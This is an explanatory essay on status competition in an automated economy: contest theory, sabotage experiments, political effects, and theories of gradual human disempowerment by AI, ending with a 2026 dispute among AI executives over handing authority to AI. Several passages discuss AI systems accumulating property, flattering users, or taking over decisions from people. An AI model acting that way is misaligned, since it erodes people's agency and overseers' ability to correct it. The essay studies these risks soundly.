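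Trammell and Patel want a steeply progressive tax on capital, coordinated across countries so that owners cannot avoid it by moving their capital. Albrecht also objects that owners could still avoid the tax by saving less. There would then be fewer machines, which would lower wages as long as workers still use machines. Trammell and Patel accept that the tax would slow growth but think it is still worthwhile. They note that a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue shared equally, would not discourage saving in their model, but it would not stop the ownership of capital from concentrating either. Such a tax would also do little to reduce competition in which people gain status by not consuming.

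Alexander's earlier Astral Codex Ten post *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a reply to a different essay about permanent inequality, lists several ways large fortunes might shrink. He thinks it fairly likely that voters would tax fortunes heavily once they no longer needed capitalism for growth and saw "immortal unemployed plutocrats lording it over them". Rich people might also divide their wealth among many children, but Alexander doubts this would help much, because some would not, and Trammell's argument requires only a few such people.

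Other critics question whether human property would survive. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, objects that Trammell and Patel tacitly assume that humans will keep owning most capital and that governments will honor property claims of any size forever. If AI systems could own property, the ones that invested best would come to own nearly everything, by the same process that favors patient human savers. *On Owning Galaxies* compares rich but weak human owners to the Aztecs, whose gold did not protect them from the Spanish.

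In a comment on that essay, Alexander defended the survival of money as one possibility among many. AI systems might keep following their makers' rules, including rules about obeying national law, and the people in charge of the transition would mostly be rich and have little wish to abolish wealth. Nobody can put a reliable probability on either outcome. But if human property lapsed, the prediction of plentiful human work would fail along with Trammell's, because customers could no longer pay for that work.

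Mowshowitz also asks why anyone should mind others being far richer. He would be happy to let others own galaxies if he and the people he loved had a thousand times more than now and never aged, although he worries that great wealth turns into power. According to Mowshowitz, Patel thinks such inequality would be wrong even if everyone were comfortable. People who felt as Mowshowitz does would have little reason to join the contest Trammell describes.

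### Where Imas and Trammell still disagree

Trammell and Alex Imas argued about this in the comments under Imas's *What will be scarce?* and again in their June 2026 conversation with Patel. Both accept that AI will create new kinds of goods as well as making existing ones cheaper, and that the labor share could fall a long way if new machine-made goods appear fast enough. They disagree about whether the new goods will outweigh people's growing demand for human service.

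The dispute is partly about which jobs to count. Trammell observed that people are hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages and still spend almost nothing on human performers. Imas replied that performers are a misleading example because they make up only a small part of his relational sector. Trammell conceded that if medicine and coffee shops are partly about human contact, spending on it may have risen a lot and might rise further.

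Imas thinks the spending of today's rich is informative about the future because they choose human service even though they can buy an enormous range of machine-made goods, which the medieval rich could not. Trammell disagreed, answering that today's rich can choose only among goods that already exist. Today's middle class is richer than the medieval rich but arguably spends a smaller share on human service, because of everything people have invented since. The future middle class might likewise spend a smaller share than today's billionaires.

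Trammell has the better argument on this point. Current spending shows only what people prefer among current goods, and neither he nor Imas can observe demand for goods that nobody has invented. Imas wants researchers to measure how much customers would pay for a service with and without a human in each part of it. Those measurements would help show which jobs depend on a human presence, but as Patel pointed out, nobody can collect them for products that do not exist yet.

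They also disagree about why people want wealth. Patel noted that Mark Zuckerberg may spend money on dancers and martial arts instructors, but keeps most of his wealth in Meta, where it pays for data centers. Imas replied that if people became satiated with what capital provides, returns would fall, and the rich would invest less and spend more. Trammell agrees that returns could fall. Even a robot that built a hundred more robots within a year could be a poor investment if the price of robots collapsed relative to the price of a ballet ticket. But a person who never tired of capital would keep saving anyway, and would eventually own most of it.

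Imas doubts that many people want to accumulate wealth for its own sake. Business tycoons, he said, have usually wanted admiration, and after making their money they bought things with it or built libraries. He agreed that Trammell's prediction would follow for someone who did want accumulation for its own sake, but "that's just not how preferences usually work". Trammell thinks there have always been exceptions, but that their heirs wasted the money or their foundations gave it away, which kept them from taking over the economy. Much longer lives would remove that check, and Imas acknowledged that much of his own account would change if people could live forever.

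## The case that competition for rank leads to conflict

Imas and Trammell disagree about what rich people will want, but both expect them to compete mainly by spending or saving. People can also compete by lobbying for an honor, spoiling a rival's work or fighting. Abundance does not remove the motive to compete, and setting a rival back improves one's position relative to that rival just as getting ahead does. An automated society might therefore be rich and still prone to conflict.

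How worrying this is depends on the form the conflict takes. There is good evidence that contests for rank waste effort, and weaker evidence that lost status makes politics more hostile. The evidence on violence comes mostly from wars, so it is hard to apply to a peaceful society where everyone has plenty.

### How rivals use up the prize

Economists often study such rivalry with a model that Gordon Tullock published in 1980. Several people spend money trying to win the same prize, and nobody gets the money back. Each person's chance of winning equals their share of the total spending, so someone who spends $30 while the others together spend $70 has a 30% chance.

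Suppose there are *n* identical rivals and the prize is worth *V* to each of them. A rival who spends *x* while the others together spend *X* can expect to gain

*Vx*/(*x* + *X*) − *x*.

One more unit of spending raises the expected winnings by *VX*/(*x* + *X*)², and it is worth buying as long as that exceeds its cost of 1. Identical rivals end up spending the same amount, so *X* = (*n* − 1)*x*. Setting the benefit of the last unit equal to 1 then gives

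*x* = *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*².

If the prize is worth 100, the results are as follows.

| Rivals | Each spends | Total spending | Expected gain for each | Expected gain if nobody spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 99 | 0.01 | 1 |

When ten rivals compete for a prize, each spends less than they would against a single rival, but together they use up 90% of what the prize is worth. They would all do better if they agreed to draw lots. But each would have a reason to break the agreement, because if nobody else spent anything, spending a tiny amount would win the prize for certain.

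In the laboratory, people spend even more than this. Sheremeta (2018), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, reports that average effort across 30 experiments with contests of this type was 72% higher than the theory predicts. At that rate, two rivals competing for a prize of 100 would spend a total of 86 instead of 50. People seem to spend more partly because they want to win. In one experiment, participants competed first for money and then for no prize. Some spent money to win even when there was no prize, and they had also spent more than the others in the contest for money. But Sheremeta also lists mistakes and impulsiveness among the explanations, so the excess doesn't only measure how much people care about rank.

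Outside the laboratory, by contrast, companies often spend very little on lobbying compared with the value of the policies they want. Economists call this the Tullock paradox. Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris (2022), in *Rent Dissipation in Simple Tullock Contests*, suggest that both this and the overspending in laboratory contests could arise because people value each extra dollar of a prize less as the prize grows. If a prize's value to them rises with the square root of its size, a prize four times as large attracts only twice as much spending. Rivals could then spend more than a small prize is worth but much less than a large one is worth.

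This would limit contests for wealth among people who already have plenty, but it might not limit contests for rank. A billionaire could care little about a second fortune but a great deal about being the richest person in the city.

### What cheaper lobbying and weapons would change

In the standard model of contests, rivals would spend just as much if AI made lawyers, lobbyists and weapons cheap. Corchón shows in *The theory of contests* that when a unit of effort costs *c*, each of *n* rivals for a prize worth *V* buys *V*(*n* − 1)/(*n*²*c*) units. Halving the cost therefore doubles the quantity and leaves spending unchanged. Two rivals for a prize of 100 each buy 25 units at a price of 1, or 2,500 units at a price of 0.01. Each spends 25 either way and still has an even chance of winning. Trammell's central case for contest goods such as advertising works the same way.

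Competition can become seriously dangerous even if the rivals spend no more than before. If the same money buys a hundred times as many lobbyists' letters, officials have a hundred times as many to read. If it buys each side a hundred times as many weapons, a war between them could be far more destructive.

AI could raise spending if it made lobbying more effective, and not merely cheaper. Corchón's formula also includes a number for how strongly effort affects the outcome, where 0 means that effort makes no difference and 1 gives the contest described above. Spending is proportional to this number, so at one-half, two rivals would spend 25 in total instead of 50.

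An advance that only one rival had would work differently. According to Sheremeta, experiments confirm that weaker players put in less effort when they face a stronger one, and total effort falls as the gap between them widens. If a few owners of capital pulled as far ahead as Trammell expects, most people might stop trying to match them. That would reduce waste in the contest for wealth, but people who gave up on that contest might start competing over something else.

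How much this matters depends on what the effort produces. A race to invent a medicine produces a medicine, while a fight over who gets a monopoly produces nothing new. People in a very rich society could also waste an enormous amount of machine output on rivalry and still live well. Waste alone is therefore a weak reason to fear status competition after automation, and harm to rivals is a stronger one.

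### Paying to hurt a rival

In *The Dark Side of Competition for Status* (2013), Charness, Masclet and Villeval tested whether people would harm others for rank alone. They recruited 585 students in Rennes and Lyon, France, and put them in new groups of three for each of ten rounds. The students had two minutes to decode numbers into letters, a deliberately dull task. They earned one euro a round regardless of output, and could read a magazine instead of working. Telling them how they ranked raised average output from about 23 correct answers to 29.

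Some of the students could then pay five cents to take a point off a coworker's score. The victim lost no money and did not find out who had done it. In any one round, 7% of students paid for sabotage, but 35% did so at least once. When the computer awarded the top scorer a gold medal and the bottom scorer a donkey hat, these figures rose to 14% and 51%. Saboteurs typically picked the person ranked just above them or tied with them. People who just enjoyed doing harm would have had no reason to prefer these targets.

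Sabotage wiped out most of the extra output that ranking had produced. Without medals, the average final score was about 25 when sabotage was possible, compared with 29 when it was not. Saboteurs directly destroyed only about 0.4 points of that difference, and nearly all the rest came from students working less. Victims worked less in the next round, and students who never sabotaged anyone worked less even when nobody had sabotaged them.

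Charness and colleagues also explain why harming a rival may be less effective than improving oneself. In a group of three, a point added to one's own score counts against both rivals, while a point of sabotage counts against only one. In a city of a million, bringing down one person would barely change most people's rank, and everyone else just below the victim would gain as much as the saboteur. Sabotage makes the most sense between close competitors for a few positions, such as two candidates for the same honor.

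An earlier experiment seemed to show that many more people are willing to destroy others' money. Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others’ Incomes?*, had 116 people, mostly students, place bets in groups of four. Two people in each group received extra money only because of where their surnames came in the alphabet. Everyone could then pay between 2 and 25 pence to destroy a pound of someone else's winnings. Of the participants, 62.5% did so, and the average person lost nearly half of their earnings this way.

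Richer players lost more, which fits a concern with rank. But players who had not received the extra money also considered whether others had won theirs by betting or received it as an unfair gift. Zizzo and Oswald suspect that the favored players retaliated because they expected others to attack them. The destruction could therefore have come from concern with rank, concern with fairness, or fear of attack.

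Staněk, Krčál and Čellárová (2025), in *Money burning is driven by reciprocity rather than spite*, designed an experiment to separate such motives. They gave each of 300 Czech and Slovak students 60 crowns and let them destroy 30 of a partner's crowns at no cost to themselves. Students also decided what they would do if they knew the partner had destroyed money, and if they knew the partner had not. In another part, they had 30 crowns and could destroy half the 60 crowns of someone who could not harm them.

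Only 1.7% destroyed money every time, as people who wanted to hurt others or finish ahead of them would. About 45% never destroyed any, another 45% did so only in response to a partner who did the same, and 6% did so to make the amounts equal.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that most people will hurt a peaceful stranger to get ahead. They do not overturn the findings of Charness and colleagues, whose students had a rank to defend because they saw a ranking on the screen every round and carried their record of first and last places with them. Students in the later experiment had little more than a sum of money to compare. The later experiment also suggests that if many people will attack only when they expect an attack, a society could become hostile because its members believe that others are ruthless, even if few of them are.

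### Risking death for rank

In *Killer Incentives*, Ager, Bursztyn and colleagues (2022) studied much larger stakes than points and pocket money, using the records of 5,081 German fighter pilots in the Second World War. The German armed forces occasionally praised a pilot by name in a daily bulletin on the radio and in the press. Ager and colleagues examined how this affected pilots who had once served in the same squadron as the named pilot but no longer did. Because they now flew separately, good weather or weak opposition at one base could not easily explain a change in both pilots' performance.

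In normal times these pilots shot down 0.7 planes a month and died at a rate of 2.7% a month. In a month when the bulletin praised a former comrade, they shot down 1.4 planes and the death rate rose to 4.1%. The best pilots mainly shot down more planes, while average pilots mainly died more often. They flew more missions and also took more risks in combat. Ager and colleagues also checked what happened when a pilot did about as well as those in the bulletin but received no mention, and found that his former comrades did not react.

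The rivalry was strongest between pilots who had served together. Pilots across the air force reacted somewhat when any pilot was mentioned, but considerably more when it was a former comrade. They did not react more strongly to someone from their home region unless they had also served with him. Material rewards such as promotion cannot easily explain this, since a stranger's success threatened a pilot's career as much as a former comrade's did. If people will risk their lives for standing among a few old comrades, they are unlikely to stop caring about it once they are comfortable.

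The study also includes a case where rank took priority over a shared goal. During the Battle of Britain, Werner Mölders and Adolf Galland were close rivals for the highest score. When Mölders had to go to Berlin for three days of meetings, he agreed on condition that Galland also stay on the ground for three days. Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, accepted, keeping one of his best pilots out of the battle to make the contest fair.

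This evidence is about how far people will go once a contest exists. It doesn't show that status competition started the war or made pilots attack their rivals. The pilots were already fighting, and the German armed forces had chosen to award prestige for shooting down planes.

In *Status Deficits and War* (2016), the political scientist Jonathan Renshon estimated countries' international standing from the diplomats they received and compared it with the standing expected from their power. Countries with less standing than expected were more likely to start military disputes and wars. This fits the idea that leaders fight to gain recognition. But governments may also send fewer diplomats to a country because they already regard it as aggressive, and a country's standing is not the same as its people's rank. Plentiful goods at home would not give a dissatisfied government the recognition it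 wanted abroad. If machines did the fighting, its leaders might also risk fewer of their citizens' lives in seeking that recognition, although this is an inference and not one of Renshon's findings.

The duel is the clearest historical example of violence between comfortable individuals. For centuries, European gentlemen who had no need to work killed one another over insults. Their wealth did not prevent this. Changes in law and custom ended it, though there is little reason to think these men's descendants care less about what others think of them.

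### Lost status and the vote

People who feel that society has pushed them down may express their hostility through politics, by supporting politicians who promise to restore their place or to punish those who have risen. Noam Gidron and Peter Hall examined this in *The politics of social status* (2017), using surveys that asked people in 20 developed democracies how high they stood in their society. Those who placed themselves lower were more likely to support right-wing populist parties. In many of these countries, men without a college degree had lost standing relative to others since 1987.

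This evidence fits the theory but does not prove that falling status changes votes. Someone who is unhappy with the country for other reasons may both report a low position and vote for a party that attacks the establishment. Gidron and Hall treat status as one way economic and cultural changes affect politics, not as an alternative to those causes.

Thomas Kurer's *The Declining Middle* (2020) follows individual workers over time as technology reduces the number of routine jobs. Kurer found that support for right-wing populists was more strongly associated with keeping a routine job while the occupation declined than with losing one. Workers who moved from routine jobs into something worse were more likely to stop voting. This suggests that political anger could be greatest during the transition to full automation, when many people still have a position to lose.

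Later effects are harder to infer. If nearly everyone lost their job, being out of work might no longer signal low rank, but most people might also be left below a small group of owners and have no obvious way to rise. Alfano and Maffettone cite research by the political scientist Gwyneth McClendon suggesting that concern for standing within a group can lead people to vote for policies that cost them money. Generous public payments might therefore not satisfy voters who felt looked down on.

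Voting for a populist party is an ordinary democratic act, and some of the grievances behind it may be justified. Neither Gidron and Hall nor Kurer shows that status loss leads people to political violence.

### Too many people for the top positions

Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of history, links competition for rank to political breakdown. In *End Times* (2023), he argues that societies become unstable when they produce many more people who expect elite positions than there are positions to fill. He calls this elite overproduction and compares it to a game of musical chairs in which the number of players keeps growing. Some of the losers, he argues, turn against the system and lead other discontented people. In 2010 he predicted rising instability in the United States and western Europe over the next decade or so, and he regards later events as confirmation.

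Tullock's model supports part of this argument. When the number of rivals for a prize of 100 rises from two to ten, their total spending rises from 50 to 90, and each can expect almost no net gain. However, losers in the model cannot overturn the contest, and Turchin's theory depends on that possibility.

Historians have objected that theories of this kind force very different societies into the same pattern. Frustrated aspirants are also hard to identify before trouble starts, which makes it easy to conclude afterward that there were too many of them. A forecast of more unrest sometime within a decade is a weak test of the theory, because many other theories could have led to the same forecast. Turchin himself thinks that falling living standards and weak public finances contribute to breakdown, so even a correct forecast would not show how much of the unrest was due to rivalry among elites.

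Under his theory, whether AI led to conflict could depend on how widely its gains were shared. If machines took over law, medicine and management within a few years, millions of people would have trained for positions that no longer existed, a sudden case of elite overproduction. But if the gains were widely shared, ordinary people would not be getting poorer, and ambitious people who lost out might find few followers. The danger would be greatest if professional jobs disappeared before societies had agreed on how to share what the machines produced.

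### Display as an alternative to fighting

Alfano and Maffettone accept that people will keep competing for rank, but argue that displaying it through consumption is better than many other ways of settling it. They say consumerism "seems preferable to overt conflict". A family that responds to the neighbors' new car by buying a bigger one may waste its money, but it does not injure anyone.

The comparison is hard to dispute, but it does not show that buying status symbols makes people fight less. People might do both, and Alfano and Maffettone offer no evidence that one replaces the other.

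Their defense of consumption also depends on people being able to buy things that set them apart. If human time replaced machine-made goods in that role, as they expect, rivals could compete over handmade chairs and violin lessons as peacefully as they now compete over cars. If that didn't happen, the rich could still compare fortunes, but people with no capital and no wage could not take part.

Even then, people could compete for status without violence. Alfano and Maffettone regard the concern for status as a remnant of old dominance instincts that different societies express in different ways. People without money to display could compete in sport, scholarship or religious devotion as well as in politics or street fights. Their choice would depend partly on what others admired. The German bulletin praised pilots for the number of planes they shot down. If it had praised them for bringing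 their squadrons home alive, the same rivalry might have made them more careful.

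## The case that status-seeking hands control to AI

People can also try to get ahead of others by letting AI make their decisions. If AI gives better advice about careers, investments or courtship than most people could work out for themselves, those who follow it gain an advantage, which gives everyone else a reason to follow it too. Everyone could end up voluntarily dependent on AI without having wanted to be.

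Unlike voluntary dependence, gradual disempowerment happens because companies and governments stop needing people, so even someone who never took a machine's advice could lose influence. Competition for status could drive voluntary dependence directly, but its role in gradual disempowerment is smaller and mostly inferred.

### Delegating to keep up

An invented game shows how people could choose to depend on AI. Ann and Ben are rivals in the same profession. Each can either make their own decisions about work and money or leave them to an AI system. The numbers measure how well off each is, with Ann's first.

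| | Ben decides for himself | Ben delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Ann decides for herself | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Ann delegates | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Ben decides for himself, Ann gets 4 by delegating and 3 otherwise. If Ben delegates, she gets 2 by delegating and 1 otherwise. She is better off delegating either way, and so is Ben. Both therefore delegate, and neither gets ahead of the other. Each gets 2, when each would have gotten 3 if neither had delegated. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and the two workers who took the dangerous job were in one too.

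The trap depends on rivalry. Suppose Ann and Ben each value running their own life at 3. Delegating to AI lowers this by 1, getting ahead of the other adds 2, and falling behind subtracts 2. If they did not care who was ahead, neither would delegate. They delegate only because rank matters more to them than the control they give up.

Ann and Ben might escape this by agreement if they face the same choice every year. Suppose each promises to keep deciding for themselves as long as the other does, and to delegate forever if the other breaks the promise. Breaking it brings 4 instead of 3 in the first year, but 2 instead of 3 in every later year. Keeping it is worthwhile if each year matters at least half as much to them as the one before. But the agreement works only if each can tell whether the other is delegating, and in a large city people don't know who takes a machine's advice at home.

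Going back could also become harder with time. If Ann and Ben delegate for ten years and lose the skill of making decisions, running their own lives might be worth only 1.5 to each of them. They would then be worse off if both stopped delegating, at least until they relearned how to decide. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect something similar across the economy. When people and companies think machines will soon take over a task, they invest less in the human skills it requires, which makes the takeover more likely.

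The game assumes that delegating has a drawback. If the AI ran Ann's life better by her own standards, she would have little to regret. The game also assumes that delegating improves a person's rank, which is not always true. A chess player who secretly uses a computer in a tournament loses standing if others find out.

Kulveit and colleagues apply similar reasoning to organizations. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose to one that lets AI make faster decisions about investment and suppliers, and a country that relies on human soldiers and planners may fall behind its rivals. These companies and countries compete for profit or security. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest that people who avoid AI could find it harder to take part in culture and keep up friendships. This is closer to competition for personal rank, but the motive is to belong rather than to outrank others.

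In a set of rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson asks whether groups might accept a slightly higher risk of catastrophe in the distant future in return for a 5% gain in relative status over the next 20 years. Economic pressure to use AI might change the culture so that more people thought it acceptable for AI to succeed humanity, and they would then take bigger risks to get ahead. Davidson offers no data either way, but he doubts that most people would accept the trade, because those who expect long and excellent lives have more to lose.

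### Institutions that no longer need people

People influence the economy, culture and the state partly on purpose, by voting, striking or boycotting a company. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people have even more influence because these systems cannot run without them. This kind of influence is easy to overlook because no large society has ever managed without human work.

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply coffee because customers can pay for it, and most customers can pay because they do useful work. If AI did that work, people would no longer earn the wages they spend. Unless owners or governments shared enough of the new wealth with them, companies would increasingly produce for the people or AI systems that controlled the money.

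Governments have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This gave them a reason to build schools and extend political rights, since they wanted skilled workers and motivated armies. Even a dictator needs police, who can refuse orders. AI could supply the tax revenue, staff the security forces, and predict and stop protests before they grew.

Culture has also depended on people, because ideas used to spread only through human minds. Beliefs that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear with those communities, which set a rough limit on how harmful a successful idea could be. If AI systems wrote, recommended and discussed most of what circulated, an idea could keep spreading no matter how much it harmed people. Davidson disputes much of the theory but agrees with this point.

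Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever while their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get necessities, perhaps because AI operations outbid them for land and energy.

Losing control of one system could weaken people's control of the others. If companies replaced most of their workers with AI, they would have more money to spend on lobbying and advertising, while the workers would have less income and could no longer threaten to strike. The companies could then win laws that favor further automation and persuade the public to accept them. The tobacco industry used its wealth for decades to influence both government policy and public attitudes to smoking.

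Fixing one system could put more strain on another. A government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, which would solve the immediate problem of poverty. But citizens would then depend on the government's payments, while the government would no longer depend on their taxes. Voters might respond by strengthening democratic control. Policy would then follow public opinion more closely, but AI might be shaping public opinion by then.

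Davidson asks why the three systems, which serve people fairly well today, would not help each other continue to do so. For example, voters could protect incomes, and people with incomes could pay for culture that was good for them. Kulveit and colleagues show how a loss in one system could spread to the others, but they do not estimate how strong these effects are compared with the forces that might correct them.

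The paper mentions status only briefly, in an appendix, which notes that people often pursue it through wealth, so ideas of success change with the economy. The paper's theory doesn't depend on status-seeking, because managers who cared nothing for rank would still have to automate if their company would otherwise fail. Status-seeking could plausibly speed up the transfer of control to AI, for instance if people admired and copied those whose AI systems had made them rich, but this is an inference from the theory and not part of it.

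### Owners who no longer need anyone else

Some people might gain power while most lose it. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) develops an argument that Rudolf Laine first made under the name L Rudolf L. He argues that once AI replaces labor, people who already own capital will be very hard to dislodge and will have little reason to care about anyone else.

At present, talent is surprisingly hard to buy. Brilliant engineers are rare, investors may not recognize them, and the best often care more about their own projects than about pay. This is why a small company with gifted founders can beat a rich competitor. But anyone who can pay for the computing power can copy a gifted AI system. An investment fund could start hundreds of companies without finding a single human founder. Talented people without money would lose their main advantage over the rich.

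Drago and Laine think this would close most of the routes by which outsiders have risen, including business, science and intellectual life. Politics might stay more open, because voters probably want human politicians. Redistribution could also reopen the contest, but they cite historical research suggesting that large reductions in inequality have come only from total war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics.

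In this account, status appears mainly as a result. Future families might trace their importance to an uncle who worked at OpenAI, as feudal families traced theirs to an ancestor who had fought in a famous battle. The ambitions of people without much capital would shrink to "local social and political games" among people they knew. They could compete for rank as fiercely as ever, but winning would no longer give them any say over the wider world.

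Status could also be a cause, although Drago and Laine do not argue this. Owners who wanted to stay far above everyone else would have a reason to oppose sharing their wealth even if they would be just as comfortable after sharing it. But Drago and Laine's argument holds even if the powerful are merely indifferent to other people. Governments and companies invest in people largely because people repay them in taxes and profits, and AI would end that return. A common reply is that parents will always want human teachers. Drago and Laine answer that governments would no longer have an economic reason to fund the schools. Parents with enough income could still hire teachers, so this answer is strongest where families depend on public money.

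Drago and Laine named their theory after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to neglect their people. But a government's source of revenue does not fully determine how it treats its citizens. Drago and Laine cite a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had natural resource income of slightly more than $8,000 a person between 1995 and 2014, and both had autocrats who had ruled since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the money, it fell only from 263 to 109.

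Norway did better still. Its oil fund holds more than $300,000 for each inhabitant, and the country remains a healthy democracy. It already had honest courts, a capable civil service and a free press when it found oil. Drago and Laine also cite research finding that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. This suggests that a country's political institutions before automation could matter a great deal. But even oil states need human soldiers and officials, whereas a government with advanced AI might not.

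### Would the owners stay in control?

Davidson accepts that most people could lose power this way but doubts that everyone would. Wages might disappear, but owners would still receive income from their capital, and AI could invest that capital for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, people could copy them until competition drove their wages down to the cost of computing. AI systems would then have little to save, and governments could tax any savings they had.

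He guesses that if developers can make AI do what people intend, a future in which all humans lose power is about a tenth as likely as either a catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals or an extreme concentration of power among a few people. That would preserve humanity's influence as a whole but do little for most people's agency.

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge disputes the common assumption that owning the capital in an AI economy would keep people in charge. He grants that humanity might live comfortably off the economy's output. But as Kulveit and colleagues summarize his argument, ownership does not preserve power when technology is changing fast. The English landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

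The aristocrats lost out to other people, however, so their example does not show that humans would lose out to machines. An owner whose AI moved money into each new industry might also avoid the aristocrats' mistake. But the AI would make the decisions, and the owner would have power only as long as the AI did what the owner wanted.

Millidge's argument also conflicts with Laine's argument that AI will protect old fortunes because money will buy all the talent a newcomer could have. Millidge's example suggests that rapid growth creates new sources of wealth that old owners are slow to exploit. Patient investors might become richer than everyone else, as Trammell expects, but only if their capital keeps its value and courts keep enforcing their claims. People with nothing to sell but their labor have little reason for hope under either argument.

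People might similarly own AI companies on paper but have little say in what the companies do. In a comment on Davidson's notes, Kulveit pointed out that Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, although the king now has almost no say in what it collects or how the money is spent. Medieval kings had a large say in both. Another commenter replied that British kings did not lose power too gradually to notice. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave way partly because they knew what had happened to the earlier ones. The example shows that a title can outlast the power that came with it, but it doesn't show that people lose such power without resisting.

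Davidson finds it especially hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China and the top AI companies would lose control. There are few of them, they deal with one another repeatedly, and truthful AI advisers could warn them in time. Ann and Ben could keep their agreement under similar conditions. Kulveit answers that a government's AI would probably serve the government as an institution rather than its current leaders. If it served a president personally, the country would be moving toward dictatorship, and officials and citizens would resist.

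Ordinary voters would be in a weaker position than any of these leaders. They could still elect politicians, but the politicians might rely on AI to draft, explain and carry out laws. Davidson thinks this could work well if everyone had an AI system that represented their political interests. Even then, voters would have few ways to punish a government that ignored the results.

### If AI serves its users

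Davidson also questions whether handing over decisions would be bad. People are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. AI that shared their goals might get them more of what they want than their own decisions would, so refusing its help could be "a grave mistake".

He even sees status as a possible safeguard, because people who let AI products addict or manipulate them will visibly do badly and lose status, while those who use AI wisely will flourish and attract imitators. This could work where the damage is easy to see. In the game with Ann and Ben, however, the person who delegates gets ahead, so imitation spreads dependence.

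Davidson describes how the safeguard could fail. Customers might prefer AI that flatters them and gives them an advantage over other people, so companies would have little reason to sell anything more truthful. People who still wanted the truth might warn the others, who would take the warning as an attack on their status and ignore it. He considers this scenario coherent but not very likely, since AI has to be truthful about anything users can check, and the companies' own employees would want accurate advice.

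He also replies that people could deal with gradual problems as they appeared, with AI's help. This is an advantage over a sudden takeover, but it would be smaller if people had by then lost the skills or bargaining power to change course.

### People who fight back

The philosopher Petr Jedlička doubts that people would accept this without resisting. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that gradual scenarios include the feedback that makes matters worse but omit the feedback that would slow the process. People interpret what is happening to them and organize. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s, and American screenwriters won protective rules on AI after striking in 2023.

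Jedlička imagines a future conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry and people who have lost jobs or autonomy because of it. He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has strong worker protections, and the Chinese Communist Party can control how companies use AI, so neither has to follow the American course. He therefore thinks countries are more likely to have different and sometimes violent histories than to slide into disempowerment together.

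This is a serious gap in the theory, though Kulveit and colleagues do not ignore resistance altogether. They expect companies to lobby against restrictions and governments to use AI-run security forces to suppress unrest. Jedlička himself notes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. The screenwriters had more success, but they could withhold their work, so resistance would probably be most effective before labor became redundant.

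Concern for status might sometimes slow the handover of control to AI. In Kurer's study of routine workers, support for right-wing populists was strongest among people who still had a job in a declining occupation. If fear of losing status turned such people against AI, their opposition would slow the handover. Kurer did not study attitudes to AI, so this is a guess.

### The dispute of November 2026

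In November 2026, AI companies quarreled publicly over handing decisions to AI. In the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) cited people familiar with internal discussions at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They said some employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. The employees' reasoning resembled the case for self-driving cars, which is that human control becomes hard to justify once machines are clearly better at preventing deaths.

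Mills connected this view with past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei had said that people would want to hand decisions to AI where lives or safety were at stake. He had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that society should not accept a "handover" to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future, though neither named Anthropic.

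Amodei rejected the view that the report attributed to him. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). He wrote that AI should remain subject to democratic processes and that society should not give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He accused unnamed rivals of using phrases such as "human control and agency" to position themselves commercially and politically while building much the same products. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei.

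Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks on the topic.

Amodei mainly argued that letting AI govern society is different from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Even with tasks, he thought companies might need to slow down or stop if automation threatened severe job losses, or if AI was building its own successors without enough human supervision. Altman also called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea". Castro observed that the executives' positions were closer than their rhetoric suggested.

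Governing differs from completing tasks, but that distinction alone would not prevent gradual disempowerment. A country could automate tax collection, then policing, then the drafting of laws, without ever voting on whether AI should govern. Each step might be sensible, and officials could still end up with little left to decide.

People can feel pressure to hand over control even if they don't want to. Mills also cited a February interview in which Amodei said that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. Those democracies would face the same choice Ann faces once Ben has delegated, but with national security at stake instead of rank.

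## The case that status competition can be made harmless

Competition for rank does harm when winning requires things like sabotaging a coworker or giving up control of one's own decisions. Two changes might reduce the harm without requiring people to stop caring about rank. People could belong to many groups that admire different things, so that more of them rank well somewhere, and governments could make the most wasteful kinds of rivalry expensive.

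### Many groups, many rankings

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked why another person's success should lower anyone's self-esteem. He answered that people can judge how well they do something only by comparing themselves with others. He imagined a man in an isolated mountain village who sinks 15 basketball shots out of 150, while his neighbors each sink only one. Everyone there considers him very good until the professional player Jerry West arrives.

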